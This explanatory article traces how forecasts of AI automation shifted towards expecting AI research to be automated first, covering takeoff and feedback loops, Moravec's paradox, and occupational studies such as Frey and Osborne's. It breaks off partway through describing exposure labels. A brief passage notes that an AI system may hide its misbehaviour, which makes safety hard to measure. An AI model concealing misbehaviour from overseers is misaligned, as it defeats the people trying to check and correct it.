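# How forecasts of AI moved from automating research last to automating it first

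## What it means for one kind of work to be automated before another

Forecasters of automation try to predict which kinds of human work machines will take over, and in what order. For decades, most expected routine jobs to go first and scientific and creative work to go late, if at all, although the roboticist Hans Moravec had pointed out in the 1980s that reasoning is easier to build into a machine than movement. Since about 2022, many of the people who model the arrival of advanced AI have put one kind of research, research on AI itself, at or near the front.

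In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson assumed that AI would take over the thinking part of software and hardware research somewhat more easily than similar work in the wider economy. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues wrote that AI may well take over AI research before most other work. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Davidson is also a co-author, so the two works are not independent.

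Research-first is the view that AI systems will do most of AI research before they do most other work. Economy-first is the rival view that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can do all of research. The two are hard to compare because "research" and "automated" can each mean several things.

AI research is the work of building better AI systems: having ideas, writing code, running experiments and training runs, and analysing the results. Many authors call it AI R&D, for research and development, but they disagree about what it includes. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the record of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts only work that makes AI systems more capable, including the design and manufacture of better chips. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also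 counts research on safety and security.

Both groups mean AI research, not science in general. A researcher who wants to improve a language model can change the code, run it, and see within hours whether a score went up. A biologist often has to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. Chan, Winter and colleagues rely on this difference. AI research happens mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success, and developers can train the next model using quick automatic checks, known as verifiable feedback, such as whether a program passes its tests. Someone can therefore consistently expect AI research to be automated early and drug discovery late. The advantage has limits even within AI research, though. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and that it can take a long time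 to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model.

### Tasks, occupations and the programmer

A task is one piece of work, such as debugging a program, and an occupation is a job made up of many tasks. Most studies of automation start from tasks and add them up into occupations. For American jobs, they usually take the tasks from O*NET, the U.S. Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks and abilities each involves.

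Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that an AI system could speed up or perform. In the best-known version, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) counts a task as exposed if a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time a person needs to do it, with no loss of quality. By design, this measure does not distinguish between AI helping a worker and replacing one, so a high exposure score is not a forecast of job losses, though people often read it as one.

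A deeper worry about adding up tasks is that a job may not be the sum of the tasks listed for it. Eloundou and colleagues conceded that most of their analysis would not hold if task lists misdescribe how people work. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Exposure Scores* that such lists leave out unspoken know-how, relationships with other people, and the way one task feeds into the next.

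A programmer's coding could be automated before the rest of her job. Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little human help, now writes all her code. Her customer wants a booking system but cannot say exactly what it should do. She still works out which features matter, drops two that would cause trouble later, checks what the agent has built and settles an argument with the team that runs the database.

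Measured by the share of code that machines write, AI has automated software engineering sooner than almost any other office job, but employers still need software engineers. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) concluded that software engineering could be among the earliest office jobs that AI begins to take over and among the last that it takes over completely. Part of their explanation is that AI developers can train models by automatically grading whether code passes its tests, but have no comparable way to grade whether it will be easy to maintain or whether it gives a customer with a vague request what he wanted. They also point out that compilers, the programs that translate human-readable code into instructions for a chip, already produce nearly all machine code and did not put software engineers out of work. Erdil and colleagues run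 Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in the claim that better environments are what is missing. The distinction between automating the writing of code and automating the whole job does not depend on that claim.

Chan, Winter and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that fit this pattern. AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026. In August, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision.

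The tasks left to people limit how much automation can speed up the work as a whole. Suppose the programmer used to spend 60% of her week writing code and the agent now does that part instantly. The other 40% takes as long as before, so she gets through at most two and a half times as much work. In general, if AI does a share *s* of the work instantly, output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*), which is ten at 90% and a hundred at 99%. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and it makes partial automation very different from full automation. In full automation, as Toner and colleagues use the term, AI systems drive the entire research process. Short of that, human work still limits the pace somewhere, perhaps in checking results, which Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect to take up more of researchers' time. The list of tasks may also grow as AI works through it, if further progress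 keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution.

Feasibility, meaning that a machine could do the work, is also distinct from deployment, meaning that people use a machine to do it. Eloundou and colleagues measured only feasibility and warned that social, economic and regulatory factors affect deployment. In March 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that actual use still covered only a fraction of what AI could feasibly do.

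Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add a further stage in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND. This is the point at which AI measurably changes productivity, labour markets or national security. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. The researchers doubt that AI will take that long, since companies can distribute software almost at once. Still, a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

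Davidson's criterion falls between feasibility and deployment. He says AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year of prioritising them, even if none has done so yet.

AI research probably has an advantage in deployment too. The people who build the models know what the models do well, can use them before release, and adapt them to their own work. One company employee at the Georgetown workshop described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have made by hand. A hospital or a law firm has to buy the tool and then work out how to use it. AI research could therefore be automated first even if AI were equally capable of other jobs.

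### Takeoff and the feedback loop

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing nearly all of it. Davidson measures it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, cognitive work includes more than desk work, such as the looking, listening, and choosing a plan that a plumber does on the job.

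Other authors use "takeoff" for other stretches of time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom meant the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Davidson separates a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact, because regulation or a shortage of physical equipment could hold back the effects of systems that already exist.

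Automating AI research speeds up further AI progress more directly than automating any other occupation. A company builds an AI system that can do some of the work of AI research and sets many copies of it to that work. The research goes faster, so the next system arrives sooner and can do more of the research than the last one, and the company puts that system to work too. By contrast, an AI system that does accountancy makes accounts cheaper but does little to produce a better AI system. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". The term now covers any rapid acceleration of AI progress that comes from AI systems doing the research that improves AI.

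The feedback loop could run fastest in software. A company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. The potential workforce is also large. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers, at running costs like today's, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers on the computers it already has, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

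Several things could slow this process. Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, experiments need computing power, some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more whether people or AI systems manage it. Economists measure the first problem with *r*, the returns to research effort, which is roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. More efficient software lets more AI researchers run on the same computers. If *r* is above 1, each round of improvement adds enough researchers to more than offset the rising difficulty, and progress accelerates. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if it is below 1, progress slows.

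Estimates from three subfields of AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean that progress accelerates. The data are thin, however, and the calculation applies only once AI does all of the research and there are no other bottlenecks. Until then, the work that isn't automated limits the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasting experts considered a scenario in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. They gave only an 18% chance that the field would then make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

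### Why the order matters

If AI research is automated first, AI can begin to speed up its own development inside a handful of companies while most other people's work changes little. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate in the outside world and suddenly have a very large impact. A company in that position might also have good commercial reasons to keep its best model to itself. Official statistics would be slow to show the change, because economic effects lag behind capabilities. Davidson's concerns about a fast takeoff apply especially to this case. There is less time for clear warnings, for studying systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe, and for the technology to spread, so power may gather in fewer hands.

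If ordinary jobs are automated first, the public can see the warning signs. Employers stop hiring for some roles and wages change, so unions and voters notice, and governments can measure and respond to the effects. Sarma and colleagues argue that labour and education ministries can wait for economic changes to appear before responding, but security agencies cannot, because a dangerous capability can matter long before it is widely used.

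The Anthropic researchers found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in highly exposed occupations since late 2022, and only suggestive evidence that employers had slowed their hiring of younger people in those fields. We would expect this early on if AI automates research first, but also if it automates the wider economy first and deployment is slow, so the findings are not evidence for either order over the other.

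The contrast between hidden and public change is a little too simple, because it depends on how far skill at AI research carries over to other work. Participants at the Georgetown workshop disagreed about this. Some thought it obvious that a system able to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected it to need expensive new data for each field, and slow trial and error in the physical world, before it could do much in medicine or manufacturing. If the second group is right, AI companies could automate their own research some time before the rest of the economy was affected. Governments could use that delay, but AI research would already have sped up by then.

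The order of automation also matters within AI research. Work that is hard to measure is hard to automate, and progress on safety is harder to measure than progress on capabilities, partly because an AI system may hide its misbehaviour. Chan, Padarath and colleagues worry that automation could therefore speed up capabilities more than the safeguards they call for.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell which kind of work is being automated first, because the best evidence, such as how much research a company's AI systems finish without help, is in company records. Even good data might not settle the argument. When AI takes over another batch of research tasks, people who expect rapid progress see a feedback loop speeding up, while people who expect a plateau reply that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check.

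## Moravec's paradox and the claim that reasoning is easier for machines than movement

Moravec's paradox is the observation that it is easier to build machines that do what people find hard, such as playing chess, than machines that do what people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room. Hans Moravec, who built mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University, described it in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer perform as well as an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give one the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The paradox is one of the few general rules proposed for the order in which machines will acquire human abilities.

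Moravec had seen in robotics laboratories that reasoning was easier for machines than movement. Moravec (1991) recalled in *The Universal Robot* that in the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and robot arms to the computers that ran their reasoning programs. The programs that only had to reason performed at roughly the level of a first-year university student. Even with the best control software, the robots could need hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon had desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move the pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

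### The argument from evolution

Moravec explained the paradox by how long each skill has been evolving. Animals have depended on seeing and moving well for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has made nearly everyone very good at both. We do them without noticing and assume they are simple. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and natural selection has had little time to improve it. People therefore reason slowly, make mistakes, and conclude that reasoning must be hard. Moravec disagreed, writing in *Mind Children* that abstract thought "is not all that intrinsically difficult; it just seems so when we do it."

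If Moravec was right, a machine should need far less computation to match people at reasoning than at seeing. The gap between machines and people is most extreme in arithmetic. In the nineteenth century William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand to 707 decimal places, and his result was wrong after the 527th. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits during a few months of testing. Moravec estimated in 1991 that an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving in the real world. He grouped common sense with perception. A medical program of the time, for example, might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles.

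In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion instructions a second. He expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

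Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. When playing chess, Deep Blue did the equivalent of about 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. He gave no independent reason for that fraction, so the comparison only weakly supports his estimate.

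Moravec also qualified the paradox in *Mind Children*, writing that reasoning works only because a much older and mostly unconscious knowledge of the physical world supports it. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) compared conscious calculation to ripples on the surface of a deep, turbulent pool. A machine can reproduce the ripples in a shallow pan because arithmetic needs almost none of this underlying knowledge, but creative work relies on it much more. He expected reasoning programs to become more useful for decades without acquiring broad common sense, even in words.

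### The flooded landscape

In the 1998 paper, Moravec illustrated the argument with a landscape of human abilities that had arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the mountain peaks. He compared growing computer power to water slowly flooding this landscape. The water had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier, when computers replaced human calculators and record clerks, and by 1998 it had reached the foothills. Moravec thought that at that rate it would cover the peaks within another half century, by about 2050.

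The hills and valleys in Moravec's landscape reflect human abilities. A computer is a universal machine, so it can run any program and has no natural talent for one task over another. People are very good at what kept their ancestors alive and poor at most other things. The ground is high where evolution made people good at a task, because a machine has more to match there.

The economist Robin Hanson thought Moravec was wrong to consider only growth in computing power. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), he pointed out that Moravec's evidence came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to depend on fast computers, and had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew. Faster hardware might do little for those problems. Moravec replied that human intelligence is mostly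 unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly had vastly more computing power, but thought that computing power determined the rate of progress for the moment.

### Where the paradox puts research

Moravec's paradox implies nearly the opposite of the view that machines will take over intellectual work last. If abstract reasoning is easy for machines, the parts of research that consist of abstract reasoning should be automated before plumbing. Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape in which higher ground is harder for machines, and he put theorem proving, the closest thing to research that he named, only in the foothills. He already had an example of machine theorem proving from 1996, when a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a modest computer and proved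 a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

But Moravec did not expect machines to take over research early. His 1991 timetable had simple general-purpose robots arriving between 2000 and 2010, robots that learn from experience in the following decade, and robots that rehearse tasks in simulation in the 2020s. Robots that reason like people would come in the 2030s, when engineers joined reasoning programs to machines that already understood their surroundings. Machines would run the companies and do the research only after 2050. He later brought this forward somewhat in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, predicting that robot scientists would have discovered most of what science knows by 2050.

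The delay follows from the condition Moravec attached to the paradox. Scientists use explicit reasoning, which machines can do early, but also intuition and common sense, which he thought engineers would have to build up from perception and movement. He therefore forecast that research would be automated neither first nor last but at about the same time as everything else, even though the paradox implies that the reasoning in research would be automated early.

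The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017; passage reproduced in Thompson 2023, *AI: The Great Flood*) that the water rising over the landscape has a critical level, at which machines can design AI. Beyond it, an intelligence explosion could quickly flood all the remaining land. This assumes that machines will learn to design AI while there are still many other things they cannot do.

Before Moravec, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, also expected machines to match physical skills last. Langlois (2002) examined Simon's 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. Simon thought that machines would probably match the brain's problem-solving within a decade, but added that "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs." A manager's analysis could then be automated before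 a repairman's work, the reverse of what most later forecasters assumed.

Simon's essay is easy to misread on this point because he also listed the advantages people still had over machines in 1960, and he put flexible problem-solving first, ahead of using the hands and senses and moving on legs over rough ground. He expected people to lose their lead in problem-solving soon and to keep the other advantages for much longer.

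Simon also distinguished what machines could do from what employers would use them for. If computers were a hundred times faster than executives at making investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, firms would give the investment decisions to computers and leave the grievances to executives, even though computers were faster at both. Economists call this comparative advantage. Even a correct ranking of which tasks are hardest for machines would therefore not settle which jobs people keep.

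Simon was badly wrong about dates. He expected machines to be technically able, well before 1985, to replace people in every function of an organisation. Langlois remarked that the 1970s are not remembered for computers that duplicated human thought. Machines were also still far from matching human perception and movement in 2002, so Simon's ranking had held up better than his dates.

### Whether anyone has tested it

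The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he objects that nobody has tested it. A test would need a sample of tasks and a measure of how hard each one is for people and for machines, and the result would depend on which tasks were chosen.

Narayanan sorts tasks into four groups by whether they are easy or hard for people and for machines. AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, because these are dull. They also pay little attention to tasks that are hard for both, such as picking hit songs, predicting share prices or reading undeciphered scripts, because these look hopeless. They concentrate on tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing football, and on those that are hard for people and easy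 for machines, such as searching the web.

A made-up example shows the effect of leaving out half the tasks. In a sample of a hundred tasks, with twenty-five from each group, knowing that a task is hard for people doesn't help predict whether it is hard for machines. Without the fifty tasks that researchers ignore, every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for machines. The paradox then seems to hold without exception, but only because of how the sample was chosen.

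The lack of a representative sample of tasks is a good objection to treating Moravec's paradox as a law about all tasks. It matters less when comparing two particular kinds of work, because it is clear without such a sample that programs proved theorems before robots could repair pipes. But a few comparisons chosen in hindsight do not reliably predict the next one.

Narayanan also finds the evolutionary story dubious. When Moravec called reasoning easy, he had in mind programs such as STRIPS, from the 1970s, which followed explicit rules to plan how to stack blocks. Such programs work in closed domains like chess, where the rules are complete, but fail on real problems, which need common sense. Narayanan suspects that reasoning, though it may be a recent skill, can't be separated from the older abilities it depends on. Moravec had made much the same point about ripples and pools, so the criticism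 applies better to people who infer from chess that AI will soon be superhuman at science.

Narayanan's best counterexample is computer vision. People cited it as an illustration of the paradox until about 2012, when deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on examples, sharply improved machines' ability to recognise objects. Much of the underlying theory dates from the 1980s, before *Mind Children*. Narayanan concludes that a similar breakthrough could come in robotics, and that the paradox gives false comfort to anyone who counts on robots staying clumsy. He is right that a fixed list of hard abilities was misleading. But the breakthrough in vision was not possible until researchers began using graphics chips, which gave them much more computing power, and Moravec had predicted that machines would gain abilities as computing power grew.

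### Erdil's conditions

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, tries to refine the paradox by arguing that age alone does not make a skill hard to automate. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil suggests that an animal gains little from communicating well when the rest of its species does it badly, so natural selection did little to improve the skill. On his account, a skill is hard to automate if it is old and if doing it better also brought a large advantage in survival or reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but general reasoning is too new to meet the first.

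Erdil also changes Moravec's account of what evolution passed on. Moravec wrote that the brain encodes a billion years of experience about the world. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes, by Erdil's estimate, while recording the connections in a brain would take about 100 terabytes, some 250,000 times as much. The genome therefore cannot specify what a brain knows, but it can specify how the brain is built, how it learns, and some basic instincts. In Erdil's view, evolution designed a very good learner, and each person learns to see and move within a single lifetime.

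Erdil estimates that the brain performs 100 trillion to 10,000 trillion operations a second. Moravec's 1998 figure is at the bottom of that range, and the figure Anders Sandberg proposed in the commentary on Moravec's paper is at the top. A single H100, a chip that AI companies use in data centres, has similar raw computing power. Today's leading models also train on far more data than any person sees. Erdil reasons that if their learning methods were as good as the brain's, they would already be superhuman at everything. He concludes that the brain must have better methods for some tasks, and he expects these to be the tasks for which natural selection was strongest.

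Moravec had written in Scientific American that it would count against his view if robots still lacked certain skills after they had enough computing power to match the whole brain. If Erdil's estimate is about right, manual dexterity now looks like such a skill. Rising computer power was not enough by itself, roughly as Hanson had suspected.

Erdil expects machines to take over a task sooner when there is a wider gap between the best people and the median after equal training. People differ little in abilities that evolution has refined, as they differ little in how efficiently their bodies use energy. The best may be ten times as productive as the typical person in work that relies on abilities evolution has not refined, such as mathematical research. Erdil calls the gap one signal among many, and sport is an awkward case for it. Football depends on perception and movement, but professionals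 seem to be far better than ordinary players, and it is hard to know how much of that gap would remain if everyone had trained equally.

By this reasoning, the tasks automated early include the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, along with software engineering, novels, music, digital art and parts of senior management. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons come later because their work demands dexterity. In-person work such as teaching or pharmacy isn't protected in the same way, since Erdil doesn't think it demands much dexterity. He calls this picture speculative, and he ranks parts of jobs, so it doesn't follow that AI will replace researchers entirely at an early stage.

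### The paradox in 2026

Two years later the broad order has held up well. AI systems now write most of the approved code at Anthropic and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while no robot can do the general work of a plumber. Moravec, Simon and Erdil were right to place reasoning with explicit rules and a definite answer early in the order of automation. Narayanan wrote that reasoning good enough to replace experts in open-ended fields such as law and science was still "very much unsolved". That is now too strong for theorem proving, but it remains fair for research as a whole, most of which even AI companies have not handed over to AI.

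Moravec thought machines would have to see and move before they could develop common sense and hold conversations, but language models learned to converse from text. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list of interview questions written with help from language models, asks whether this confirms the paradox or violates it, and whether Moravec underestimated how far text and images from the internet could substitute for physical experience. It seems to do both in part. Robots still lag behind, as the paradox implies, but machines did not need bodies to learn to reason. Automated driving, which depends on perception and movement, has also advanced faster than a simple reading of the paradox would suggest. Narayanan points out that driverless cars are already on public roads and are much safer than human drivers.

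The reason the order held is less clear. Mathematics and programming are recent skills in which people differ greatly, as Erdil's account requires, but they also offer verifiable feedback. Narayanan suggests that a shortage of such feedback, more than anything about biology, may be what limits machine reasoning in fields such as law. Both explanations predict early progress on proofs and code, so that progress cannot show which is right. Their predictions differ for work that is recent in evolutionary terms but slow or difficult to check, such as running a company or judging which research question deserves a year's effort. AI research includes a good deal of this work. Under Erdil's rule, machines should be able to do the reasoning it involves early, provided that developers can find enough data to train on. If feedback is the main limit, that ability should come late.

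## Occupational studies from routine work to language models

Moravec ranked human abilities by how long they had been evolving. Economists who studied automation asked instead which tasks people understand well enough to write down as instructions. Nobody can list in advance the steps that lead to a discovery, so until language models arrived, most of the influential studies of jobs put research among the last work to be automated.

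### Tasks that people can write down as rules

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Watching the temperature on a steel finishing line is routine. Driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque were non-routine because people could do them, but in 2003 nobody could state the rules they followed. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had described this difficulty in 1966, writing that "we can know more than we can tell".

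They illustrated what a computer does with the loom Joseph-Marie Jacquard built in 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. One surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to weave his portrait. Later computers were much faster, but they too followed stored instructions that specified in advance what to do in every situation, so someone had to know the procedure first.

Autor and colleagues put this into a small model of the economy. Output *Q* depends on routine labour *R*, computers *C* and non-routine labour *N*:

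*Q* = (*R* + *C*)^(1−β) × *N*^β, with β between 0 and 1.

*R* and *C* are added together because computers can replace people in routine work, but not in non-routine work, *N*. When computers get cheaper, firms buy more of them, and each hour of non-routine work becomes more productive because it has more routine work to draw on. If β is one half, quadrupling the total amount of routine work doubles the value of an extra hour of non-routine work. For example, a lawyer gives better advice when she can search every precedent in minutes.

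The researchers checked the model against government descriptions of American jobs from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, people did less routine work and more analysis and communication, and the change was largest in the industries that were adopting computers fastest. Those industries had hardly changed in the 1960s, before most firms had computers. The researchers estimated that the model could explain 60% of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

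Research is non-routine almost by definition. On this model, computers help scientists rather than replace them, because they do the calculations and literature searches and leave scientists more time for work only they can do. But this conclusion depends on how programmers built software at the time. Autor and colleagues wrote that creative and problem-solving tasks "do not (yet)" lend themselves to computers because computers need explicit instructions. They knew that researchers were developing neural networks, but noted in a footnote that these had played little part in the computer revolution so far.

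### Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks

In 2004, Levy and Murnane gave a left turn against oncoming traffic as an example of something too complicated to program. Six years later, Google announced that its modified Toyotas could drive themselves. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) concluded that computers were no longer limited to routine work, because with enough data a program could learn a task that nobody knew how to describe.

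Frey and Osborne argue that engineers can automate a task once they can specify it, which means having a measure of success that a computer can readily evaluate. Large datasets help supply such a measure. Google, for example, could judge its translation software against United Nations documents that human experts had translated into six languages. Such a measure is close to what AI developers now call verifiable feedback, and the idea could have led Frey and Osborne to expect early automation of any research whose results are easy to check.

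They went another way. They argued that, given enough data, it was already largely possible to automate almost any task except those that ran into one of three engineering bottlenecks:

- **Perception and manipulation.** Robots struggled to identify and handle irregular objects in cluttered places such as homes, and to recover after dropping something.
- **Creative intelligence.** This is the ability to come up with ideas or objects that are both new and valuable, including scientific theories as well as poems and recipes.
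- **Social intelligence.** Negotiating, persuading and caring for people all depend on reading emotions and on a great deal of unspoken common sense. Chat programs of the time could not pass for human even when the conversation was only text.

To quantify the bottlenecks to automation, Frey and Osborne used O*NET data on 702 occupations, which together covered about 138 million American jobs. They and a group of machine-learning researchers hand-labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if the best equipment available, given enough data, could do all of its tasks, and a 0 if not.

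They then described every occupation by nine O*NET scores that correspond to the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stood for creative intelligence. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others stood for social intelligence. The scores measure how much of each ability a job demands. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is at the low end of the scale and open-heart surgery is at the high end.

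The last step was a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that learns from labelled examples without assuming a straight-line relationship. It assigns each occupation a hidden "automatability" value *f*, assuming that occupations with similar scores should have similar values, and converts that value into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)). An *f* of zero gives a probability of one half, and large negative values give probabilities near zero. The results sometimes contradicted the labels people had supplied. Waiters had been labelled not automatable but received a probability of 94%, while surveyors had been labelled automatable but received 38%.

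Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and predicting the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different splits. Given one occupation they had labelled 1 and one they had labelled 0, it ranked the pair correctly about 89% of the time. This is a good result, but it measures agreement with the researchers' opinions in 2013. If the researchers had all been wrong about creative work, the classifier would have reproduced their mistake just as accurately.

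Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American employment was in occupations with a probability of computerisation above 70%. Another 19% had a probability between 30% and 70%, and 33% had one below 30%. The 47% figure was an estimate of how much employment it could become technically possible to automate "perhaps over the next decade or two". Frey and Osborne said explicitly that they were not estimating how many jobs would actually be automated, but newspapers and politicians often repeated the figure as a forecast of job losses.

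They did suggest reading the probabilities as a rough timeline. Transport, factory and office jobs would go first, along with many in sales and services. Progress would then slow while engineers worked on the dexterity needed for repair and maintenance. Managers, teachers, artists, engineers and scientists would come last, once machines had creative and social intelligence.

### Why the research occupations scored so low

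| Occupation | Probability of computerisation |
|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 1.5% |
| Chief executives | 1.5% |
| Software developers, applications | 4.2% |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% |
| Software developers, systems software | 13% |
| Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | 35% |
| Computer programmers | 48% |
| Mathematical technicians | 99% |
| Telemarketers | 99% |

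Computer and information research scientists are the occupation in the list closest to AI researchers. They scored 1.5%, the same as chief executives, and ranked 69th lowest of 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne attributed the low scores of scientists and engineers largely to the creative intelligence their work requires. The average originality score was 51 among low-risk occupations and 32 among high-risk ones. Mathematical technicians scored 94 percentage points higher than mathematicians because they mostly apply known methods, while a mathematician's listed tasks include developing new principles, which demands originality.

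Frey and Osborne thought it unlikely that computers would take over highly creative occupations in the following decades. Programs could already produce novel work. AARON had made thousands of line drawings that galleries exhibited, and another program composed music in the style of particular composers. The hard part, they thought, was telling a program which new works were good, because people cannot state their creative values clearly, disagree about them and change them over time.

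This argument applies much better to fashion than to mathematics. Nobody can write down what makes a dress beautiful, but a proof is either valid or not, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. Research involves both kinds of judgment, since a proof can be valid and still not be worth having. The nine scores did not reflect this difference because they included originality but not how easily someone can check the result or how much data exists to learn from, even though Frey and Osborne had made both central to their account of what computers can do.

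Their treatment of software shows the same gap. They wrote that even the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable", and that large databases of code might eventually allow algorithms to learn to write programs to a human's specification, which is a good description of what happened. Yet the classifier gave applications developers only a 4.2% probability of computerisation, because their job demands originality, and gave programmers, who mostly write code to specifications that others have drawn up, 48%.

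None of the 70 occupations that Frey and Osborne labelled by hand came from the government's group of computing and mathematical occupations. The classifier therefore extrapolated its figure for computer scientists from other occupations, such as physicists and chief executives, whom they had labelled as safe.

Their predictions have since held up better for driving than for creative work. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities, which supports their view of driving over Levy and Murnane's, although most lorry and taxi drivers still have jobs.

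### Altman's reversed order

OpenAI released the image generator DALL•E 2 in April 2022. In *DALL•E 2*, a blog post about the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a decade earlier people had expected AI to affect physical work first, then cognitive work, and perhaps someday creative work. He wrote that it now looked as if AI would "go in the opposite order".

Altman's remark is roughly accurate as history. Most forecasts, including Frey and Osborne's, put creative work last, but they did not clearly put physical work before cognitive work. Autor and colleagues expected computers to take over the routine parts of both, and Frey and Osborne put office clerks in the same early wave as factory workers, with plumbing and repair later. The order Altman described was closer to his own earlier view. According to Fortune (2023), in 2014 he described a future in which machines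 did impressive technical work and creativity was left to people. In October 2023 he told a conference that creativity "has been easier for AI than people thought".

DALL•E 2 avoided the obstacle that Frey and Osborne had described. Nobody had to state what makes a picture good, because the system learned from a very large number of pictures and captions that people had made, and users could choose the best of several attempts. Learning from examples had already overturned the old rule that computers could automate only routine work.

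Image generators were weaker evidence about research, because a person who asks for a picture has already decided what it should show. They showed that machines could carry out creative work on request, but not whether machines could decide which experiments were worth running. In the same post, Altman described a world in which good ideas limit what people can do, so he still expected people to supply the ideas.

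### What language models could speed up

The first large study of jobs and language models appeared in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. Eloundou and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, did not look for bottlenecks. They applied their test, whether a language model could halve the time a task takes without loss of quality, to the tasks in O*NET and gave each one a label:

- **No exposure (E0)** if the answer was no.
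- **Direct exposure (E1)** if a model like ChatGPT could do so by itself.
- **Exposure with added software (E2)** if the model alone could not do it, but a program built on top of the model could, for example by searching a company's files.

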